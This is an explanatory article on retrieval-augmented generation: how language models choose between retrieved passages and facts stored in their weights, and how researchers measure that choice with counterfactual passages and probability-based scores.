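# How Language Models Learn to Answer from Retrieved Passages Rather than from Memory

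## Two sources of an answer: the passage and the model's memory

A large language model can answer a factual question from its weights or from text that a person or program adds to the input alongside the question. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they store many facts in a form that nobody can read directly. Search assistants and company chatbots depend on the model using the supplied text, but the weights also contribute to every answer, and readers can't tell from the answer which source it came from. This hardly matters when the two sources agree, but if they conflict, or if the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, the person asking may get an outdated fact or a guess.

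The answer to "Who is the President of Peru?" changes often. According to ABC News' *Keiko Fujimori is inaugurated as Peru's president following a narrow election victory* (2026), Fujimori took office on 28 July 2026 as the country's ninth president in a decade. A model whose training text ends before that date can't have learned from it that she became president.

### How a model arrives at a name

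A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until the tokens that actually come next, across an enormous body of text, get high probabilities. The model learns facts as a by-product, since predicting sentences about Peru well requires putting the right names in them. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as what a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. A model's parametric memory, or "memory" for short, is the part of this knowledge that it can state with no supporting text in its input.

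Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of an answer y. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model's training text stops in early 2022, when Pedro Castillo was president of Peru, it might give "Castillo" a probability of 0.80 and "Fujimori" 0.05 when asked who the president is (the figures are invented). With a passage z, such as a news report of Fujimori's inauguration, placed before the question x, the relevant quantity becomes p(y | x, z), and the probability of "Fujimori" might rise to 0.95. The passage changes the input but not the model's weights. *RPO* (2025) writes y_p for the answer without retrieved text and y_{n+p} for the answer with it. The double subscript is apt because an answer given with a passage can still come from memory.

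Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a search system to find passages for the language model. Rijo (2026) describes the usual steps in *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation*. Before any question arrives, a program splits the collection into chunks of at most a few hundred tokens, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector, and the database returns the nearest chunks. Many systems also run a keyword search, since vectors miss exact strings such as product codes. A second model, called a reranker, then scores the candidates against the question and drops the weak ones. The remaining passages go into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them, and the language model generates the answer by predicting tokens as usual.

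Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system searched 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, 100 words each, and joined each of the best few to the question separately. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

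where p(z | x) is the weight that the search component gives to passage z. Suppose it gives 0.7 to the news report and 0.3 to a page on Peruvian geography. "Fujimori" then gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. "Castillo" keeps about 0.25, nearly all of it by way of the geography page, which leaves the model with nothing but its memory. Current systems usually put all the passages into one input, so the sum disappears from the arithmetic, but memory still has its say in the same manner.

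Lewis and colleagues tested how much changing the passages changes a model's answers. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked their model questions like the one about Peru, swapping the searchable copy of Wikipedia while leaving the weights alone. With the 2016 copy, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the dates didn't match, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders from the 2018 copy and 4% of the 2018 leaders from the 2016 copy. Most of these answers therefore depended on the retrieved text, but the system could sometimes answer without it. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, it was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, whereas a system that can only copy from its passages would have scored zero.

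Even within a single phrase, neighbouring words may come from different sources. When the model wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway, a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* had a large weight at the start of the title and little weight over the rest of it. Without any passages, the generator still completes the title once it has "The Sun".

### Six cases and three policies

Memory can be right or wrong about Peru, and a passage can be right, wrong, or about something else altogether. Let the right answer be Fujimori and the stale memory Castillo. For the wrong passage, take a page from the December 2018 Wikipedia, which names Martín Vizcarra. What the model ought to reply depends on a policy that somebody has to choose:

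- Passage only: answer from the passage or decline.
- Passage first: prefer the passage, and use memory where the passage lacks the answer.
- Memory first: prefer memory, and use the passage where memory has nothing firm to offer.

The table gives the good answer under each policy, for a model that is confident of what it remembers.

| Memory | Passage | Passage only | Passage first | Memory first |
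|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Fujimori | Fujimori | Fujimori |
| Right | Wrong | Vizcarra | Vizcarra | Fujimori |
| Right | Lacks the answer | Decline | Fujimori | Fujimori |
| Wrong | Right | Fujimori | Fujimori | Castillo |
| Wrong | Wrong | Vizcarra | Vizcarra | Castillo |
| Wrong | Lacks the answer | Decline | Castillo | Castillo |

No policy yields the true name in every row where one of the sources has it, and the person asking doesn't always want the true name. A historian who asks what the 2018 page contains wants Vizcarra, so a model that "corrects" the page to Fujimori gives the wrong answer. A traveller who asks who governs Peru today wants Fujimori. A law firm that must trace every statement to a file will want the model to decline to answer if the passage is the geography page, even though the answer is in the model's memory.

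Training a model to give the correct answer whenever either source contains it might avoid the choice between them. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) built the training data for *Divide-Then-Align* roughly this way. They sorted questions by whether the model answers correctly without passages and by whether the retrieved passages contain the answer, which doesn't distinguish false passages from irrelevant ones. If at least one source has the answer, the preferred reply is the correct one. If neither has it, the preferred reply is "I don't know", and they reject even the correct answer because they think rewarding it may encourage unfounded speculation.

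This is a sensible training target, but the model still needs a policy for choosing between the passage and its memory, because it doesn't have the labelers' knowledge of the truth when it answers. If the passage and the model's memory name different people for the same office, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the passage is false or the memory is out of date. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. A date on the page or the model's own uncertainty may help, but neither is enough to determine which source is right. Augenstein lists when a passage should override memory among the questions that research has underexplored.

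The number of questions each policy gets wrong depends on how often each row of the table comes up. For Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, Sun and colleagues counted 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions. The passages alone had the answer to 2,125 of them, and memory alone to 40, so relying on memory first would have lost far more correct answers than it gained. For the 13-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, memory alone covered 1,978 of 11,108, or about 18%. These models are old, and a model that remembers more has fewer questions in the lower half of the table. On TriviaQA, memory could answer 29% of the questions for the smaller model and 51% for the larger. Passages shrink such differences. *KBM* (2024) compared models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on the WebQA questions and found an accuracy gap of 28.87% without passages and 3.05% with them.

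Developers often set the policy with a sentence in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, has sample wording for two of the three policies. Its passage-only prompt requires the model to decline when the documents lack the answer, even if the user insists. Its passage-first prompt makes the documents the default and allows some of the model's own knowledge where the question needs it and the model is confident. This second prompt covers gaps in the documents but has no explicit instruction for the harder case, where a document contradicts something the model is sure of.

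Giving memory priority over the passage is rarer. The closest example is a training method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), which aims to keep a model relying on its reliable memories when passages are misleading. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers correctly without passages, its accuracy with conflicting passages in one test set was 32.47% under ordinary prompting and 89.61% after the training. The gain is large, but the measure excludes every question on which the model's memory is wrong, where trusting memory would produce wrong answers.

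The table also draws one distinction too sharply. *FAITH* (2026) describes cases in which the retrieved passages never state the correct answer but still lead the model to it through related cues. A report that Alberto Fujimori's daughter won the June runoff doesn't give her first name, but a model that remembers the family can supply it.

### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied passages, whether or not they are true, and correct if it agrees with the facts, whatever the passages contain. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, criticize existing approaches to question answering for often conflating the two.

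The 2018 page shows how faithfulness and correctness can conflict. If a model is given that page and asked who the president of Peru is today, the answer "Martín Vizcarra" is completely faithful to the page but incorrect, while "Keiko Fujimori" is correct but unfaithful to the page.

Ma and colleagues had annotators judge whether the documents supported each sentence of an answer, and then had a separate annotator check the facts using web searches and reference works. A sentence can therefore be supported or unsupported, and true or false, in any combination, including a false sentence that faithfully repeats an outdated source. Their opening example is harder to classify. A document gives 1949 as the publication year of *1984*, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it, though he wrote it in 1948. They treat this as relying too much on a correct but misleading source. But the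 document doesn't give the year he wrote the book, so the answer misreads it, and a strict grader would mark the answer both unsupported and false.

A model that declines to answer can also be faithful but get no credit for correctness. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, notes that a response may properly acknowledge missing evidence and still fail to answer an answerable question. Conversely, a response can contain the expected answer but surround it with unsupported claims. *Orbit AI* scores correctness against an expected benchmark answer, as most tests must, but answer keys go out of date, so one written in December 2018 would still give full marks for "Vizcarra".

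The policy determines which score deserves more weight. Under a passage-only policy, the model should be faithful to the passage, and someone else must ensure that the documents are true. Under a memory-first policy, a low faithfulness score may be what the designer wanted.

### From extractive readers to models that search

Early question-answering systems had little chance to answer from memory instead of the passage. Researchers trained extractive readers, which mark where an answer starts and ends in a passage, on collections such as SQuAD. Stanford released SQuAD in 2016, and every answer in it is a stretch of a given Wikipedia paragraph. An extractive reader can mark the wrong words, but it cannot produce a name that the paragraph lacks. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Training on these questions was an early form of training in abstention,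 or declining to answer, which later systems needed far more.

Models that generate answers, instead of copying them from a passage, can also draw on memory. In February 2020 a Google team posted REALM, which trained a language model and its retriever together, starting in pretraining. According to Rijo, it beat earlier methods on three benchmarks by 4 to 16 points. RAG, which followed in May, joined a ready-made retriever to BART, a 400-million-parameter generator, and fine-tuned them together. It scored 44.5 on Natural Questions, against 41.5 for a leading extractive system and 36.6 for the better of two versions of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model answering from memory alone. Fusion-in-Decoder, which *Retro-li* (2024) lists among the systems that later outperformed RAG, was trained specifically for question answering. Atlas continued the pretraining of a T5 model with a retriever attached.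 *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) notes that the passages retrieved during this training varied in quality, so Atlas had to rely on memory when they were poor.

Larger models made much of the special training optional. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) added retrieved text to the question for ten existing models, and the smaller ones improved significantly. In *RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Llama 65B scored 55.8 on TriviaQA from memory, 72.6 with passages and no extra training, and 75.4 after fine-tuning to use them, so most of the gain came from supplying the text. Today's assistants also run the searches. Rijo cites an analysis by the firm Peec AI of 5 million queries from April 2026, in which ChatGPT ran about 2.1 searches per prompt and Gemini 3 ran roughly nine. The model, or a component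 beside it, rewrites the user's question into those searches, so memory can also influence which passages are retrieved. For example, an assistant that takes Castillo to be president may search for and retrieve news about Castillo.

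## Testing which source an answer came from

Since an answer given with a passage can still come from memory, accuracy with true passages proves little about whether the model used them.

In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory and 85 when each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The net gain from the passages is only 25 points. If no passage did any harm, the model answered 25 of the 40 questions for which it needed the text. If the passages caused the model to miss five questions it could answer from memory, it answered 30 of those 40.

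Two different models could also score 85. One relies on every passage and misreads 15% of them. The other answers from memory on the 60 questions it knows and uses the passages only for the rest. To tell them apart, a tester can alter the passages for those 60 questions so that each supports a false answer. The first model will give about 51 of the false answers (85% of 60), and the second will give none.

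### The procedure

The tester first asks every question without a passage, which is called a no-context probe, and records the answer. The instructions should allow "I don't know", because a lucky guess looks the same as a remembered answer. One correct answer may still be luck, so *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps only questions that all the tested models answer correctly repeatedly. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead had each model write out the background to its answer, then gave it that text as a passage and asked again. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 changed its answer 3.9% of the time and the open model Vicuna-33B 16.6%. They dropped the questions whose answers changed, because the model's memory was evidently not firm.

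The tester then sorts the questions into known and unknown, separately for each model. The unknown group mixes questions on which the model declined with questions on which it gave a wrong answer. These are worth keeping apart, since a true passage contradicts a wrong memory just as a false passage contradicts a right one. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) defines a rate for each direction:

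stubborn rate = P(correct with a false passage | correct without a passage)

persuasion rate = P(correct with a true passage | wrong without a passage)

A model that always follows the passage has a stubborn rate of 0 and a persuasion rate of 1. A model would have to distinguish true passages from false ones to score high on both.

Next, each question gets a true passage, a counterfactual passage (supporting a false answer) and a passage without the answer. Lai and Huang (2026) generate such sets of three in *FutureBench*. For an unknown question, the true passage shows whether the model can find the answer in a text. For a known question, the counterfactual passage shows whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. The passage without the answer shows whether the model declines, guesses or falls back on memory. A true passage for a known question reveals almost nothing about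 the source, but it can show whether adding a passage disrupts answers that were already right.

Each reply to a counterfactual passage then gets one of four labels: the passage's answer, the remembered answer, a refusal, or something else. If a model remembers Keiko Fujimori as Peru's president and receives the 2018 page, "Vizcarra" counts as the passage's answer and "Fujimori" as the remembered one. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* also records whether the reply or the model's written reasoning mentions that the passage and memory disagree, which the name alone would not show.

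Finally, the tester compares the answers to each question across conditions. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of passage answers from 40% to 42% on 1,000 conflicts. The same increase could come from 20 replies switching to the passage answer and none switching away, or from 200 switching to it and 180 switching away. The prompt changed 20 replies in the first case and 380 in the second.

### Swapping one name for another

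The quickest way to make a counterfactual passage is to replace the answer with another name. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) turned this into a standard method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program selected questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location, and replaced every occurrence of that answer in the passage. The main version used a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a passage about the First World War had the United States declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Other versions used an alias of the true answer, a name with a chosen level of popularity, or a deliberately absurd answer of the wrong type.

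They fine-tuned T5 to answer questions with one retrieved passage each, then tested it on altered passages. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. For a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, that figure reached 75%. The ratio also rose with model size. On questions whose answers appeared in the training data, it was under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

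Most of this memory came from fine-tuning. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The filter can't separate these causes, because a model that answers correctly with the original passage may have read the answer there, and Longpre and colleagues didn't test the model without a passage. Training on less relevant passages raised the ratio. Adding altered passages to the training data cut it from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and raised accuracy on questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%.

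A follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found much less memorization in Fusion-in-Decoder, which is trained on several passages per question. Its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA when the passages reliably contained the answer. Much of the high memorization measured in 2021 therefore came from training with a single passage.

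Name-swapping also damages the text. Human graders judged 84% of the main substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages, and picked out the intended answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals. Extractive readers can only copy from the passage, so their memorization ratio was close to zero, but the damage still affected them. On questions they had answered correctly before the swap, they gave neither the original answer nor the substitute at least 15% of the time.

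Newer pipelines have the same trouble. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) converted 99,094 of 174,640 questions (56.7%). Most failures were questions whose answer isn't a recognizable name, so the test covers little beyond names, dates and numbers. One altered passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. The program doesn't update pronouns or shortened names, so "he" or a bare surname can still point to the true answer. One of the three examples printed in the paper still has "the Maldives" where the substitute, Sri Lanka, should be. An audit found no such leftovers, but it covered only 200 passages, all from SQuAD, and the Maldives example comes from TriviaQA.

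Even a clean substitution can leave clues to the original answer in the surrounding text. Xie and colleagues replaced Washington with London in a passage that also mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. A model that gives the original answer may be relying on memory, or it may be making reasonable use of the rest of the sentence. Substitution tests therefore tend to overstate how much models prefer memory.

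### Writing a passage, or inventing the subject

Xie and colleagues replaced the edited text with passages written from scratch. They picked a false answer of the right type, had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it, and used a second model to check that the passage did support it. One passage described the Mauritanian town of Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a royal palace and an entry on the government's website as evidence. Models that had often answered from memory when names in a passage were swapped mostly gave the false answer when shown these passages.

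The written passage removes the contradictions but adds evidence for the false claim. A model that accepts Néma is responding to the mentions of a palace and an official website as well as to the claim itself, so the test partly measures how persuasive the writing is. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared one-sentence false claims with fluent passages of about 120 tokens on 31 open models. The passages raised the share of answers that followed the supplied text in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

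Some of that could be an effect of length. In Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, placing 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered that share in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. A fair comparison of short and long counterfactual passages therefore requires padding the short ones.

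Testers can also ask about something that doesn't exist. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, mixed real names such as Adele with invented ones such as Udo König, and discarded any invented name that appeared in the training data. A model can't have learned facts about an invented person, so a specific answer that matches the passage almost certainly came from the passage. But this tests only whether the model can read the passage, and doesn't show which source it would use if the passage contradicted its memory. A model may also guess from the name, since "König" may be enough for it to answer "German" when asked about nationality.

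### From counting answers to measuring probabilities

The memorization ratio leaves out every reply that gives neither the original answer nor the substitute. A model that gives the original 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times has a ratio of 20/70, or 29%. A model that gives them 2, 5 and 93 times has the same ratio, although it rarely gives either answer. Papers that report the ratio should always include the share of other replies.

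Counting also treats a narrow win like a landslide. With access to the model's probabilities, a tester can compute the gap between the passage's answer y_c and the memory's answer y_m:

gap = log p(y_c | x, z) − log p(y_m | x, z)

where x is the question and z the passage. If the 2018 page leaves "Fujimori" at 0.60 and "Vizcarra" at 0.30, the gap is −0.69. If it leaves them at 0.99 and 0.001, the gap is −6.9. Both replies would say Fujimori, but in the first case a slightly stronger passage might have changed the answer.

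Du and colleagues measure the change across all possible answers. Their persuasion score belongs to a passage and their susceptibility score to a question:

persuasion(z, x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × log [ p(y | x, z) / p̄(y | x) ], summed over answers y

susceptibility(x) = Σ p(z) × persuasion(z, x), summed over passages z

Here p(z) is how often passage z occurs in the test, and p̄(y | x) is the probability of an answer averaged over all the passages. Suppose a test uses only the news report of Fujimori's inauguration and the page on Peruvian geography, equally often, with a model that remembers Castillo. Given the report, the model assigns probabilities of 0.95 to Fujimori, 0.03 to Castillo and 0.02 to everyone else. Given the geography page, it answers from memory, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. The averages are 0.50, 0.415 and 0.085. Each passage then has a persuasion score of about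 0.50 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), so the susceptibility is also about 0.50.

The geography page changed nothing, but it scores as high as the news report because both are equally far from the average. The scores depend on the mix of passages, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't show which answer became more likely. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a targeted persuasion score that does. In its simplest form, the score is the probability of a chosen answer with the passage minus its probability without one. For "Fujimori", the news report scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the geography page scores zero. In a test on 500 questions about official languages, some passages scored high although the model's top answer never changed to the one in the passage.

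Du and colleagues tested their scores on 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language, with 100 names and 600 short contexts for each. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, contexts whose answers the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59% of the kinds when the question was open, but only 34% when it was yes-or-no. For 73 of the 122 kinds of open question, the model was significantly less susceptible to context for real names than for invented ones, so a test that used only invented names would overstate how much the model relies on context. To save computation, they looked only at the first token of the answer, which can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi".

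### Normalized Context Utilization

Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, proposed a score in June 2026 that measures how much of a model's uncertainty about the true answer a passage removes. For a true answer of k tokens, the uncertainty without a passage is

S_prior = −(1/k) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

and S_post is the same quantity with the passage z in the input. Dividing by k keeps long names from looking less certain than short ones. Normalized Context Utilization is then

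NCU = (S_prior − S_post) / (S_prior + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and any result below 0 or above 1 is cut off there. If a passage raises "Fujimori", treated as one token, from 0.05 to 0.95, the uncertainty falls from 3.00 to 0.05 and the NCU is 0.98.

Or tested three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's commercial model gpt-4o-mini on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Each question appeared with no passage, with a true passage, with a passage in which a made-up name replaced the answer, and with the true passage surrounded by irrelevant text. Replies were limited to five tokens, which left no room for reasoning. An answer counted as given if its average probability per token was above 0.05.

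The table shows how often the true answer passed that threshold. The fifth column divides the false-passage figure by the no-passage figure.

| Model | No passage | True passage | False passage | False ÷ none | NCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% | 34.9% | 65% | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.9% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 64% | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.9% | 91.8% | 42.5% | 76% | 0.868 |
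| gpt-4o-mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 47.1% | 76% | 0.777 |

One paper concludes that the commercial model kept its own answer in 47.1% of cases where the text contradicted it, and that small models are better at extracting facts from a text. Irrelevant text made little difference to any of the models.

The 47.1% is the share of cases in which the true answer kept a probability above 0.05, which could happen even when the passage's answer stood at 0.90. By counting all remaining cases as following the passage, Or gives the two smaller models an adherence of 65% to 67%. But those models knew only about half the answers, and a model can't override a passage with a fact it never learned. The fifth column roughly corrects for this. There, the commercial model and the largest Qwen are level, but a difference between large and small models remains. Larger models may recognize the made-up names as forgeries,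 as Or acknowledges.

The low NCU of gpt-4o-mini has a similar weakness. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 99.9% and a true passage lowers this to 99%, the reply is still right, but the formula gives about −9, which the cut-off turns into 0. This can happen more often with models that have memorized more, and gpt-4o-mini had memorized the most. Without the cut-off, its average was −7,779, which Or attributes to division by numbers close to zero.

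### Errors of the test itself

Exact string matching rejects correct replies that are worded differently. Longpre and colleagues checked 40 replies that their program had classed as neither the remembered answer nor the passage's answer after a same-type swap. A fifth of them did give one of the two answers, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. Searching the reply for a name can instead count an answer that the model rejected, because "The page names Vizcarra, but the president is Fujimori" contains both names. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model choose between the remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". This makes grading unambiguous, but it also shows the model the remembered answer.

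Short replies also cause errors. Fouilhé and colleagues had each model generate ten tokens, then searched them for the two names. This limit can cut off a reply before it reaches a name, and it leaves reasoning models no room to reason. As a check, they also compared the probabilities of the two names directly. Across models, the two methods agreed closely on how often answers came from memory (a correlation of 0.98) and less well on how often they came from the passage (0.73). They differed mainly because models sometimes gave a third answer, and the probability comparison covered only the two names.

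The same study shows why the no-context probe matters. In that probe, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the books' authors. When a passage gave a conflicting author, the smaller models almost never answered from memory, but this doesn't show that they followed the passage over memory, because they had no remembered answer to give. On capitals and official languages, models from 1.4 billion parameters upwards recalled at least 85% of the answers, so a conflicting passage did test which source they used. Testers also need several wordings of each question, since wording alone changed one model's share of memory answers by 95 percentage points.

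A language model used as the grader can also rely on its memory instead of the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 models an answer key with false answers and asked them to mark replies strictly against it. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The graders made their worst errors on replies that matched the false key, which are the replies a model gives when it follows a counterfactual passage. Such a grader would therefore make the tested model look less reliant on its passages than it is. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same questions, and plausible false answers misled most graders less than random ones. For short answers, a list of accepted spellings for both names avoids most of the risk, but long answers can draw on both sources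 at once and still need a grader that can read them.

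## What models do when the passage contradicts their memory

When one readable passage contradicts a model's memory, most models give the passage's answer. But published figures range from almost complete reliance on the passage to frequent reliance on memory, sometimes for the same model. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers made the passage and what else they put in the input.

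### Swapped names and fluent passages

The eight models that Xie and colleagues tested often answered from memory when the passage had been altered only by swapping in a different name, but they mostly followed passages newly written to contradict their memory. The three commercial models, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, all 2023 versions, were the least likely to adopt a swapped name, even though the prompt instructed them to use the passage. When the input contained two newly written passages and none that supported the remembered answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM 2.

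The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model kept its remembered answer despite a written passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the claim went against common sense, or the question strongly suggested the remembered answer. Fluent writing worked less well on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps. With two opposing passages, the ratio on StrategyQA was 44.9% for Vicuna-7B and 32.1% for Vicuna-33B, compared with 1.7% and 4.6% on PopQA.

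Following the passage was sometimes right in this test, because the written passage supported the true answer when a model remembered a wrong one. Before any filtering, GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrongly from memory. The name swap replaced the correct answer in the model's own text, so it seems to work only for questions the model answered correctly from memory. If so, the two conditions covered different questions, and the comparison probably overstates the effect of coherence.

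### The three-regimes account

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the findings only seem to disagree because researchers studied three different situations. If the input contains only a passage and a question, the model's choice between passage and memory should depend on the quality of the passage. If the input also includes the model's own answer, the choice should depend on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions name the source to use, the choice should depend on the instructions.

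The experiment used 450 PopQA questions and five recent models. The passage was a single false sentence naming, for example, the wrong director of a film. In one condition, it stood alone before the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. A smaller run on 100 questions told the models to use either only the document or only their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

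| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time.

The first column fits poorly with the claim about passage quality. A bare sentence offers no evidence, yet four of the five models accepted it almost every time. The experiment never varied passage quality, so the claim rests on comparing the 2021 name-swapping study with the work of Xie and colleagues. Those studies also used different models. The models in the earlier study were fine-tuned on single passages, which accounts for much of their reliance on memory. A narrower claim fits the evidence better. Models resist because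 of leftover clues to the true answer, such as the Washington Monument in a passage about London, and a bare sentence contains no such clues.

The second column shows that an earlier answer matters, but not necessarily because it "activates" the model's memory. Once the answer is in the conversation, the model has two texts that disagree, and it may be keeping its replies consistent. The effect also depended on format, since GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98% of the time when the user's message only reported the model's earlier answer. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

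One of the contradictions that Jeripity Venkata sets out to resolve is between two results from the same study. The account contrasts Xie and colleagues with a paper credited to Augenstein, but the reference for that paper leads to the preprint by Xie and colleagues. That preprint reports that models answer from an opposing passage when it is the only one, but often give the remembered answer when another passage supports it. The three situations are still worth distinguishing when comparing studies, but they describe experimental designs better than they explain what models do.

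### Confidence in the answer and the size of the error

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models reject a passage more often when they are sure of their own answer or when the passage is far from the truth. They had GPT-4o write questions from pages about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, then altered the answer in each page by varying amounts. They multiplied or divided most numbers by up to ten, moved years by up to a century, and changed names in three steps, from a slight variant (Bob Green became Rob Greene) to an absurd one (Blob Lawnface).

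The table separates cases where only the model's memory was right from cases where only the passage was right. The remaining replies gave neither answer.

| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: took the false answer | Passage right: took it | Passage right: kept the wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
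| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

These models, all from 2024, rarely stuck with a wrong answer from memory when the passage corrected it. They differed mainly in how they treated false passages. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones nearly twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore resist false passages without ignoring more of the true ones.

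Models were slightly less likely to follow the passage when they were more confident in the answer they remembered. Wu and colleagues tested this on the models that expose their probabilities, measuring confidence as the probability of the remembered answer without the passage. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the rate at which the model followed the passage was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the topic and the model. Even a fully confident model would therefore follow many false passages.

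Models also rejected larger errors more often. A model that roughly remembers a dose can reject a figure ten times too high, but it has little basis for rejecting one that is 20% too high. Models therefore most readily adopt the false answers that a human reader is also least likely to notice.

### How well known the fact is

A model sees the capital of France far more often in training than the director of an obscure film, so it ought to hold on to the capital more firmly. In the three-regimes experiment, most models clearly did so once they had given their own answer. Between the least and the most viewed Wikipedia subjects, the share of false answers then fell from 95% to 72% for Claude and from 85% to 54% for Llama. All five models also gave fewer false answers about well-known subjects when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge. Llama's share fell from 56% to 27% there. With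 the false sentence alone, only Llama showed a clear difference. (The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but in its results that is the rate for obscure ones, and the rate for well-known facts is 71.0%.)

Part of this gradient may be due to gaps in the models' knowledge. Without any passage, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "remembered" answers about obscure films were probably guesses. When Llama was told in a single message what it had said before, it gave up 83% of its wrong answers but only 57% of its right ones. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two.

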